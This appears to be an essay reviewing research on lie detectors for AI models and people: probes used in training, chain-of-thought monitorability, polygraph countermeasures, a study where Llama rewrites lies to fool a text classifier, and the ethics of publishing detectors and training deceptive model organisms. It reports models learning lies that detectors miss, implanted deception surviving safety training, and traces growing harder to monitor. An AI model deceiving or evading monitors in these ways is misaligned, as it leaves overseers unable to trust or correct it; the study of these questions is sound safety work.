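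Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes still worked after a model was trained against them. They had a small model write five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, then used DPO to favour the reply that a probe scored as least toxic. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe's AUROC on the trained model was still 0.977. New probes fitted to the trained model reached 0.926. When an ordinary text classifier chose the replies instead, toxicity fell further, to 11%, but new probes reached only 0.770. They suggest that training on a probe's choices creates pressure to preserve the internal features that the probe uses.

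The researchers also penalised the model directly by adding the probe's toxicity score to the quantity that training minimises while the model learned to predict toxic comments. Toxic replies rose to 35%, compared with 38% without the penalty. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained ones did about as well as those on a model that had never been penalised. The researchers ran each experiment only once and measured toxicity on 100 comments, so the difference of three replies could easily be chance.

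The most ambitious attempt, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), aimed to reduce hallucination. It used a probe to find claims that a 12-billion-parameter model had probably made up. The model then had to keep, retract or correct each one, and other probes rewarded it for properly retracting or correcting false claims. After training, the model made 10% fewer false claims, without making fewer claims overall. The reduction was 58% when the probes also checked its answers during use and the model inserted corrections as it wrote, so most of the improvement came from the checking rather than the training.

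The reward probes worked just as well on the trained model as on the original. Prasad and colleagues credit their decision to run those probes on a frozen copy of the original model during training, so that the model being trained couldn't raise its score just by changing its own activations. They accept that longer training might still lead to evasion. A frozen copy isn't always enough, because Cundy and Gleave also used the original model's activations to detect lies, and some of their models still learned to tell lies that the detector missed. An important difference is that Cundy and Gleave scored undetected lies higher than the truth, whereas nothing in the hallucination experiment specifically rewarded false claims that the probes missed.

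### Simplified lies and simulated preferences

The preference for lies in both lie-detector studies came from a formula, and nobody measured how often real labellers would choose an undetected lie over the truth. If that rate is well below 73%, the pressure to deceive would be weaker. The formula also leaves out everything else that makes an answer good. Real labellers often choose the more helpful of two honest answers, but every comparison in these studies was between a truth and a lie. A model in ordinary training would therefore get a much less consistent signal about whether lying is rewarded.

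The lies were simple too. All the relevant facts were in the conversation, and an answer counted as deceptive if it contradicted them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also counted some omissions. In one example, an activist asks an AI assistant how preparations for a protest are going, and the assistant has information that her personal data has leaked to the company she is protesting against. An answer that omits the leak can count as deceptive even if everything in it is true. None of the models had to hide a lasting goal or a secret that appeared nowhere in the conversation, and neither study tested models that write long reasoning traces.

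Another AI model, GPT-4o, labeled which answers were deceptive. In the larger study, its labels matched those of human judges 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement rate is as high as the rate of undetected deception reported for the largest model, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figure.

These experiments also cover only one round of an arms race. In each, researchers briefly trained a finished model with a fixed detector. Comparing small models with large ones doesn't show what would happen if a developer improved the detector after each round and used it to train the next model. No published study appears to have tested this with lie detectors.

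OpenAI's successive models offer some evidence about how easily models can be monitored over time, but not about the effect of lie detectors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor through its reasoning traces than GPT-5.6 Sol, based largely on tests that instructed it to evade monitoring. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a later OpenAI document reporting that monitoring became harder still in some tests.

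This decline may have little to do with detection pressure. OpenAI researchers looked for causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), which covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business publication Инк. They found that better pretraining and some design changes help models solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can give a model more control over what it writes in its traces. Both abilities could make traces less informative even if no developer penalised a model for what its traces revealed. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, and Инк adds that in some tests the models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

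In the final step of the toxicity experiments, the closest thing to a second round, Wehner and Fritz trained new probes on the finished model. The new probes worked well, but Wehner and Fritz didn't then train the model against them.

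## How people adapt to lie detectors

People have had about a century to learn to beat the polygraph, so if lie detection makes people better liars, there should be some evidence by now. A countermeasure is anything a tested person does to change a lie detector's result. In laboratory studies, countermeasures have defeated polygraphs, brain-wave tests and brain scans, but mostly after an expert had coached the volunteers. Liars who worked out their own countermeasures did much worse. Language models can disguise a written lie even for someone with no training.

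### What coaching can do

*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts, Raskin and Kircher, 1994) reports that about half of 80 people who were guilty of a mock crime and coached in countermeasures beat the test. The study also included 20 guilty people who weren't coached and 20 innocent people. All 120 came from the general community, and the examiner used the methods of real investigations. The countermeasures were hard to detect, either from the recordings or by watching.

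Some polygraph tests check whether a suspect recognises details of the crime, rather than whether they are lying. In an experiment with 40 people, Honts, Devitt and colleagues found that countermeasures also made this kind of test less accurate (*Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test*, 1996).

Brain-wave tests look for signs of recognition. When people see something familiar and significant, such as the name of an object they stole, their brains tend to produce a larger electrical response about a third of a second later. In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information* (Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues, 2004), students committed a mock crime and then took such a test. It caught 9 of the 11 guilty students who hadn't been coached to beat it, but only 2 of the 11 who had.

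In a second experiment, the researchers tested the same group once a week for three weeks. The test caught 12 of 13 students in the first week and 6 of 12 in the second, when they used countermeasures. But their slow responses that week showed that they were doing something to beat the test. In the third week they took the test as they had in the first, and their response times looked normal again, but it caught only 7 of 12. The coaching may have had a lasting effect, though with so few people it's hard to be sure.

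Brain scans seem no harder to defeat. In *Lying in the Scanner*, Ganis and colleagues (2011) reported that countermeasures reduced an fMRI test's accuracy on individual volunteers from 100% to 33%.

All these volunteers had expert help and little to lose, so the results show that countermeasures can work but not how often real suspects succeed with them. A spy would have more reason to practise than a student earning course credit, but also more to fear. The National Research Council found that neither theory nor the available data settled how higher stakes affect the polygraph. Fear of being caught might make liars easier to detect, or fear of a false accusation might make honest people react like liars.

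The council also stressed that its laboratory accuracy figures came from people with no training in countermeasures. The same is generally true of the 74.4% pooled accuracy for software that detects lies in text, so these figures don't show how well detectors work against people who are trying to beat them.

### Liars without a coach

Most people who take a polygraph test have had no expert training in countermeasures, but many try them anyway. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, tested 192 people, half of whom had stolen an envelope containing $1 as part of the study, and promised everyone a $1 bonus for passing. Afterwards, 89.6% of the guilty participants and 45.8% of the innocent ones said they had tried at least one countermeasure.

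These attempts made no clear difference to the guilty participants' scores. Otter-Henderson, Honts and Amato also found that untrained attempts had no effect in *Spontaneous countermeasures during polygraph examinations*, a mock job-screening study of 80 people.

Reading about the test may not help much either. *Information Does Not Affect the Validity of a Comparison Question Test* (Honts and Alloway, 2007) describes an experiment in which some participants were given a book on the polygraph, including possible countermeasures, a week before being tested. The study found no effect on the test's validity, but it had only 40 participants, in four groups of ten, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

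The arms-race argument holds only partly for the polygraph. People can beat the test, but most liars don't work out how on their own. Few people take it often enough to learn from their results, whereas a language model can do so in training. An intelligence service can coach its agents, but an ordinary suspect would have to find a teacher, and the United States has prosecuted people who taught countermeasures.

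### Giving the job to a language model

A detector that reads text is easier to prepare for, because a liar can revise a statement before submitting it, or have a chatbot revise it. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared how well people and a language model could make such revisions.

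The detector was a classifier trained on true and invented stories about everyday life, and it was right about 78% of the stories it hadn't seen. The researchers chose only stories that it had classified correctly with at least 80% confidence, then asked people and Meta's Llama 3.3 to rewrite them so that the verdict changed. A rewrite had to keep the story's meaning, sound natural and stay within 20 words of the original length. After each attempt, the rewriter saw the classifier's new verdict and its confidence. Rewriters had up to ten attempts but had to stop once the verdict changed.

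The researchers started with 330 people and 330 runs of Llama. They excluded 37 people who failed attention checks and 52 runs in which Llama had cut the story too much. Another 349 people then judged whether the rewritten stories still fitted a summary of the original. People's rewrites tended to drift from the original meaning, so the researchers dropped the 70 with the lowest ratings, but they didn't need to drop any of Llama's. This left 501 valid attempts, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

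| Result | People | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the classifier came to accept as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| True stories that it came to classify as lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Average rewrites needed for the best result on a lie | 4.2 | 2.4 |

Llama was much better than people at making lies look true, but it was almost useless at making truths look like lies. Pfründer and colleagues found that people changed the wording differently depending on their goal, roughly as psychological theories of lying predict. Llama made larger changes, but they nearly always made a story look more truthful, even when it was told to do the opposite. The researchers suggest that training models to be helpful and honest may leave them with a poor representation of how lies read. That explanation is speculative, and the main experiment tested only one model, with simple instructions.

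Rewriting alone accounts for some of the success. The researchers also asked Llama to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning lies or detectors in the prompt. A single paraphrase got 35.4% of the lies past the classifier. When the prompt said that the aim was to make the lie sound true, the first attempt succeeded 53.8% of the time. Any change might have made the classifier less confident about some of these stories, but that can't explain the 18.4-percentage-point gap between the two instructions.

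The first-attempt figures are probably more realistic for a job applicant, who wouldn't normally see the employer's detector respond to each draft. The 90.6% figure is a better guide to what could happen if the vendor offered a public demonstration or the applicant could practise on a similar classifier.

The experiment has other limits. It used only one classifier, and another might have different weaknesses. Participants rewrote other people's stories about events such as a breakfast with a niece; they were not defending an alibi. Someone who submits a polished written statement may also have to repeat it in an interview, where the chatbot can't help.

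Still, a liar with a chatbot needs neither expert coaching nor an understanding of what the detector looks for, and the need for both makes the polygraph harder to beat. People who disguise a lie themselves may also spoil the story. Their rewrites tended to change its meaning, while Llama's mostly preserved it.

Chatbot companies could try to make their models refuse such requests. This wouldn't stop anyone from using a model like Llama 3.3, which people can download and run themselves. A company also has no reason to refuse a request for a plain paraphrase, which was enough to hide about a third of the lies.

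### Honest people keep the false alarms

When liars evade the detector, it still wrongly flags just as many honest people. Suppose 1,000 people submit statements, 100 of them lie, and the honest people all write their own. Assume the detector is right about 78% of the liars and 78% of the honest people, and that the success rates for Llama apply to every lie the detector would otherwise have caught.

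| What the liars do | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write their own statements | 78 | 198 | 28% |
| Ask for one plain paraphrase | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| Ask once for a version that sounds true | 36 | 198 | 15% |
| Make up to ten rewrites with feedback | 7 | 198 | 4% |

In the last row, a flag is evidence of honesty, because only 4% of the people flagged had lied, compared with 10% of everyone tested. An employer that rejected everyone flagged would turn away 22% of the honest applicants and 7% of the liars, leaving a higher share of liars among the remaining applicants than if it had not used the detector.

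Honest people could use a chatbot too. This seems fairly safe, since a plain paraphrase made only 0.8% of the true stories look like lies. It might even help people whom the detector would otherwise flag, such as an asylum seeker writing in a second language. The experiment can't confirm this, because the only true stories it used were ones the classifier had already accepted. If chatbots do help, the honest people still at risk would be those who write in their own words, perhaps because they think telling the truth is enough. Those who use a chatbot may face a different suspicion, since an official could take the polished wording as a sign that the story isn't theirs.

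Honest people have even fewer options with a polygraph. In the 2001 experiment, where lower scores suggest deception, innocent participants who tried countermeasures averaged −3.9, compared with 4.6 for those who didn't. Honts and colleagues concluded that the attempts backfired. That may be right, but the participants chose whether to try countermeasures. Some may have done so because they were already nervous, and the nerves could have lowered their scores anyway.

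Examiners may also treat an attempted countermeasure as proof of guilt, although nearly half of the innocent participants in the experiment had tried one. A police sergeant in Ohio testified in 1999 that it is "only done for one reason, and that's to cover deception". Three instructors from the US government's polygraph school judged which participants had used countermeasures, and none did better than chance. Of their 44 accusations, 21 were against innocent people.

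An honest person who does nothing unusual may be only slightly more likely to pass a polygraph than a trained liar. According to William Iacono's figures, reported by Undark, the polygraph correctly identifies about 75% of guilty people but only about 57% of truth-tellers. About half of the coached liars in the 1994 experiment beat the test. These figures come from different research, so they aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that coaching could remove most of the difference between a liar's chance of passing and an honest person's.

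Officials, interpreters and lawyers often write up someone else's account, and the person may never see the wording that a detector judges. Because people can make true stories look like lies, the verdict can depend on who wrote the statement down, and a hostile official could get an honest person flagged without changing the facts. Participants succeeded in making truths look like lies 52.2% of the time, but they were doing it deliberately and with feedback, so that rate isn't an estimate of how often it happens by accident.

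### What an update costs

Developers can update a detector once they know how people beat it. The clearest example is brain-wave testing, where researchers on both sides have adapted several times. After the 2004 results, Rosenfeld's laboratory introduced a new version of the test in 2008. More than a dozen later studies, most from the same laboratory, fairly consistently found the new version accurate and resistant to countermeasures.

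*The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (Lukács, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested the protocol on 60 people and was the first published check from outside the laboratory that developed it. The protocol resisted countermeasures when the researchers compared the response to the critical item, such as a detail of a crime, with responses to all the irrelevant items together. It was "severely vulnerable" when they compared that response only with the strongest response to an irrelevant item.

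Examiners can use the first method, which is more secure, but in earlier studies the second method wrongly flagged slightly fewer innocent people. The second method, which looks for the strongest response, is also useful when investigators don't know the right answer themselves, such as which of several cities a terrorist plans to attack.

A detector can also seem to resist countermeasures by chance. In the first of the 2004 experiments, one scoring method caught 6 of 11 guilty students whether or not they used countermeasures. In the second, the same method caught 9 of 13 guilty students who didn't use countermeasures but only 3 of 12 who did.

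Text detectors could be trained to recognise rewriting. Pfründer and colleagues found that simple classifiers could tell the rewritten stories from the originals about 80% of the time. But honest people use chatbots too, so such a detector would also flag them. If 90 of 100 liars and 450 of 900 honest applicants had used a chatbot, a perfect test for rewriting would flag 540 people, of whom only one in six had lied.

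Another option is to make the threshold stricter. The original classifier missed 91% of the lies that Llama rewrote, but its AUROC on these rewrites was still 0.77, so it still generally rated the lies as less truthful than the true stories. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them. But Llama had to stop as soon as a lie passed, while a real liar could keep rewriting until the lie passed by a wide margin. The experiment also left out the true stories that the classifier was unsure about, and a stricter threshold would flag their writers first.

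A vendor could retrain the detector on new examples of disguised lies. Doing this properly requires statements known to be true or false, which are expensive to collect from people. The vendor then has to measure the error rates again, because the old ones no longer apply, and repeat the work when a new chatbot writes differently. The liar has little comparable work to do, because chatbot companies improve their products anyway.

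Keeping the detector secret would be cheaper, and fewer lies would get through because liars would get no feedback. But an honest applicant it flagged would find it harder to show that it was wrong.

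## What researchers should publish, test and hold back

Researchers must choose between openness and secrecy, as vendors do, but usually earlier. When they publish a paper on a lie detector, they decide how much to release of the code, the training examples and the list of lies the detector misses. Many papers also include a short ethics or impact statement, which gives some idea of the misuse the researchers had in mind.

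### The misuse that ethics statements mention

Evasion of detectors is the most common concern in a sample of eight papers from 2023 to 2026 on detecting or measuring deception in AI systems, and five of the eight discuss it. Hollinsworth and colleagues write that training pressure may teach a model to deceive in ways the monitor misses. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, note that detailed descriptions of detectors could help someone train models that are harder to catch. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, raises a similar worry about reporting the weaknesses of probes, and *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) raises one about a model trained to evade its detector. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026), a study of language models playing the party game Werewolf, warns that describing how deceptive players behave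 could help future systems hide their deception.

Four of the eight warn against trusting a detector too much. For example, *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives failures as much prominence as successes so that nobody mistakes its method for a reliable monitor. Pacchiardi and colleagues and *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, focus more on the risk that people could use their prompts to make models lie or produce other harmful output.

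Seven of the eight statements don't mention testing people for lies. *The Geometry of Lies* calls lie detectors "dual-use", but the misuse it describes is someone using a detector of concealed knowledge against an AI model that is honestly refusing to answer. *Tells of a Lying Machine* comes closest to a warning about people. It says nobody should treat the work as a deployable lie detector and asks users to distinguish lies told in a game from lies in the real world.

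The sample is small and not random, so the count is only weak evidence of how common such warnings are across the field. Omitting a warning is also reasonable in some of these papers, since a probe that reads a model's activations can't be run on a person.

### Publishing methods and failures

Outsiders can find mistakes in a detector only if they can see how it works. Cooney and colleagues could correct the 96% detection rate claimed for an earlier probe because its developers had released their code. Von Klinski and colleagues could test eight earlier probes for the same reason, and they also released their own code and data.

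Kumar's paper shows what readers can learn from a published failure. Kumar trained probes on Google's Gemma 3 models, and they separated answers given under honest and deceptive instructions almost perfectly. But when the prompt also asked for an unusual writing style, the probe for the largest model did no better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.485 across eight styles. When Kumar added examples in four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four rose to 0.983. Kumar concludes that the failure was entirely due to narrow training data.

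This seems to be only part of the explanation. Between the two tests, Kumar also changed which layer of the model the probe read. In the paper's own figures, a probe at the new layer already had an AUROC of 0.921 on the four styles left out of training, without any of the extra examples. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the change of layer. Readers can work this out only because Kumar reported the failed probe as well as the successful one.

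Kumar also reports that in 29% to 41% of one dataset's "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. The probes scored these examples much like real lies, so they may have been detecting the instruction rather than the lie. A buyer who saw only the near-perfect accuracy could not know this.

The argument for secrecy is that deceivers can read the same papers. Kumar replies that a user could trigger one of these failures without skill or bad intent, just by asking for a different style. Hiding them would therefore leave defenders less prepared without doing much to hinder attackers. This is a good reason to publish simple failures, but it doesn't apply to a weakness that took months of work to find.

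*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* defends its evasive model partly by saying that the model "confers no capability beyond defeating this monitor". That isn't very reassuring, because defeating the monitor is what a deceiver would want to do. Its other defence, that developers who know about an attack can prepare for it, is better, but developers don't all need the details at once. In computer security, researchers often tell the maker of faulty software about a flaw privately and publish the details later. Lie-detection researchers could do the same, with a deadline for publishing even if nobody has found a fix.

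The US government has prosecuted people for teaching others to beat the polygraph. Chad Dixon, who coached people for government tests, was sentenced to eight months in prison in 2013. Doug Williams, a former police polygraph examiner, got two years in 2015 after training undercover agents who had told him they wanted to hide crimes from federal examiners. Both cases were about coaching people to lie to the government, not about publishing information on the polygraph. Both men pleaded guilty, so no jury decided how far the law extends.

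The prosecutions could discourage useful work, even though a researcher who publishes a detector's weaknesses is in a different position from a coach whose client has said he will lie. Scientists need to study countermeasures to find out how well a detector works, and honest people may want to learn why it could wrongly flag them.

Publishing a detector's failures matters most when it is meant for use on people. Converus kept the disappointing results of its Colombian field test to itself, so Haitian police recruits who might have wanted to challenge their scores could not use them. Researchers and vendors should publish error rates and say which lies and which groups of people a detector handles badly. There is a much stronger case for withholding the working details of a deliberate attack.

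### Training models to lie

Detectors that do well on prompted lies often fail on models trained to hide something, so developers who test only on prompted lies could end up trusting a detector that misses the lies they most need to catch.

To build their lying models, Cooney and colleagues wrote instructions that described a secret and when to deny it. They had another AI model write about 2,000 questions, recorded how the original model answered them under those instructions, and had a third model edit the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the original model on the questions and edited answers, so that it would keep the secret without being told to.

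Training a secret into a model doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. Smith and colleagues had hoped to solve the labelling problem by training known beliefs into models, but came to doubt this because such training mainly shapes what a model does, not what it believes. When Cooney and colleagues tested an earlier model that other researchers had trained to believe its user was female, it still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. A lying model is therefore worth building only if researchers also check what it believes.

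The training can also have wider effects than intended. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned to show antisocial personality traits. On a task that tested honesty, they told deceptive lies about 48% of the time, compared with 34% for the original models. Such changes may be hard to undo. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove deliberately implanted deception, and one form of that training taught the models to hide the deception better. Researchers should therefore keep models trained to lie separate from any model they intend to deploy.

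Starace and colleagues argue that this research should go ahead under rules modelled on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. They would rate each project on how many ethical principles its misuse could violate, how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The worst of the five ratings would set the project's level, and each level would include the safeguards of the levels below it.

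| Level | Research covered | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deception that researchers reveal immediately, as in a tutorial | Standard research practice and documentation |
| 2 | Longer deception in a limited setting or with consent | Isolated storage, access controls and publication guidelines |
| 3 | Deception that could cause significant or lasting harm | Work on detection alongside the deception, institutional oversight and monitoring |
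| 4 | Methods designed to evade detection or that could cause irreversible harm | Notice to regulators, outside security audits and limits on publication |

One argument against restricting research on deceptive models is that deception appears in capable models anyway, so restrictions would only leave developers less prepared. This is a good reason not to ban the research altogether, but it doesn't show that any particular lying model is worth building. Researchers still have to explain what they could learn from it that they couldn't learn from a safer one.

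The fourth level also seems too broad. Cooney and colleagues think training lying models against detectors is an important next step, but this would count as designing them to evade detection. A small model that hides its guess about a user's gender could then need the same safeguards as a powerful agent that hides a plan for sabotage. It would make more sense to base the level on what the model could do if it escaped the laboratory or someone copied it.

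### Training with a detector or keeping it for checking

A detector provides better evidence about a model if nobody has used it to train that model. Suppose a developer has 100 models, 20 of them deceptive, and a detector that flags 80% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. If the developer uses the detector only for checking, 4 deceptive models and 76 honest ones pass, so 5% of those that pass are deceptive.

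Now suppose the developer trains the models against the detector, and the deceptive ones learn to pass as often as the honest ones. Then 95 models pass, of which 19 are deceptive. Passing is no longer evidence of honesty, because 20% of the models that pass are deceptive, the same share as before the test.

Training might work much better than this. If it made 16 of the 20 deceptive models honest, only about 4% of the models that passed would be deceptive, slightly fewer than if the developer used the detector only for checking. But 95 of the 100 models would pass in this case too, so the developer couldn't tell from the results whether training had produced honesty or evasion. A second detector with the same error rates, kept out of training, could help, because it would flag about 20 models if training had produced evasion and about 8 if it had produced honesty.

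Researchers who favour using detectors in training point out that training without them rewards convincing lies if human raters prefer those lies. Hollinsworth and colleagues want to catch deception before training reinforces it, and Pacchiardi and colleagues suggested in 2023 that developers could use lie detection to reward honesty. In experiments so far, training with detectors has sometimes made models more honest and sometimes taught them to evade the detector. Hollinsworth and colleagues use the detector only for labelling to reduce the risk of evasion.

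The detector kept for checking has to differ enough from the one used in training. Natarajan and colleagues trained 16 probes, each aimed at one kind of deception, and found that many gave similar scores. Scores from six of them, including the probes for white lies, forgery and evasion, had correlations of 0.84 to 0.97. If a developer trained a model with one of these six probes and kept another for checking, the two would probably have much the same blind spots.

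Training a new probe on the finished model may not solve this either. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tried it, the measured rate of undetected deception hardly changed. A detector that uses a different kind of evidence, such as the reasoning trace, might be a better check.

OpenAI tries to protect that evidence by hiding reasoning traces from the automated graders that score its models during training, as it describes in "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training" (September 2026). A grader without access to a trace can't reward the model for making the trace look innocent. But the same model writes both the trace and the answer, so training it to give better-looking answers could still change its traces. Hiding traces also doesn't settle whether developers should train models with activation probes.

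The safest policy is to keep at least one good detector out of training, and to choose one that works differently from any used in training. Developers should also report how many models they tested before one passed, because discarding the failures also favors models that evade the detector, though less strongly than training against it does.

### Limiting use on people

Whether a restriction makes sense depends on what the researchers are releasing.

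| Material released | Possible use on people | Restriction that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of an activation probe | None | None needed |
| Examples of lies and honest answers by models | Training a classifier to judge human writing | A licence condition and a clear warning |
| Instructions for a language-model judge | Judging emails or interview transcripts | A clear warning and the chatbot company's own rules |
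| A classifier trained on human statements | Judging people directly | Access for approved researchers only, until independent tests are complete |

A licence can forbid particular uses. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence came with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and its banned uses include producing information for law enforcement or asylum decisions. A similar licence for a lie detector could ban its use on people, which might deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect.

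Licences are hard to enforce against anyone else. The researchers would have to discover misuse that could happen in private, then pay for a lawsuit. Copyright also protects only the code and text, so a vendor could read the paper and write its own version of the method.

Documenting a detector's limits takes much less effort. Researchers could state that they haven't tested it on people and that its error rates don't apply to humans. If a vendor ignored the warning and cited the research in its advertising, a journalist or a rejected applicant's lawyer could quote the warning.

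Good documentation would also give separate results for different kinds of lies. In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten datasets, but its results on individual datasets ranged from 0.984 down to 0.374, which is worse than guessing. Someone who knew only the average could badly misjudge how well the probe would work on a new task, even with the same AI model.

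Staged release means giving a tool to a few approved users before deciding whether to release it more widely. The guidelines for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, suggest limiting access in this way as one possible response to a risk of misuse, as *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) shows in its completed checklist. The drawback is that fewer outsiders can look for mistakes. For a detector of human lies, this is probably worth accepting for a while, because developers can't take back copies of a tool once it is public. But the approved users should include critics who are free to publish what they find.

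### Responsibility for people tested later

Employers or officials who use a detector on someone, and vendors who exaggerate its accuracy, are mainly responsible for the consequences. Researchers may share some responsibility if they could have foreseen the misuse, their work made it noticeably easier, and they could have taken a reasonable precaution.

The NeurIPS guidelines draw a similar distinction. Under them, it is reasonable to point out that a better image generator could produce deepfakes, but a paper on a general method for training neural networks needn't mention that the method could help people build deepfake generators faster. By this standard, a paper on activation probes needs little discussion of use on people, but a paper on judging honesty from text should address it.

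Researchers often reply that someone else would have done the same thing anyway. Pacchiardi and colleagues, for example, argue that publishing their lying prompts adds little risk because bad actors could easily have come up with them. This may be a good reason to publish, but it doesn't excuse leaving out a one-sentence warning. Researchers also justify their work by the good others could do with it, such as auditing dangerous models, so they can't reasonably disclaim all responsibility for foreseeable harm by others.

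Ethics review does little to fill the gap because it mainly protects people who take part in a study. *DecepEval* reports that its volunteers gave informed consent, and both Kumar and *The Geometry of Lies* report that no human subjects were involved. These statements answer the usual questions, but an asylum seeker whose interview an official later runs through a lie detector isn't a participant in any of these studies. Under American federal rules, ethics boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. This helps stop boards from blocking research whose political implications they dislike, but it leaves no one to consider the asylum seeker's interests.

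Conferences could ask anyone submitting a lie-detection paper whether the method could be used on people and, if so, what is known about its errors. The ratings that Starace and colleagues propose for deceptive AI could help them answer. A tool that judges truthfulness from the text of asylum interviews would rate badly on severity, reversibility and vulnerability, because a mistake could send someone back to danger. Authors could still give a careless one-line answer, so reviewers would have to be willing to ask for a better one.
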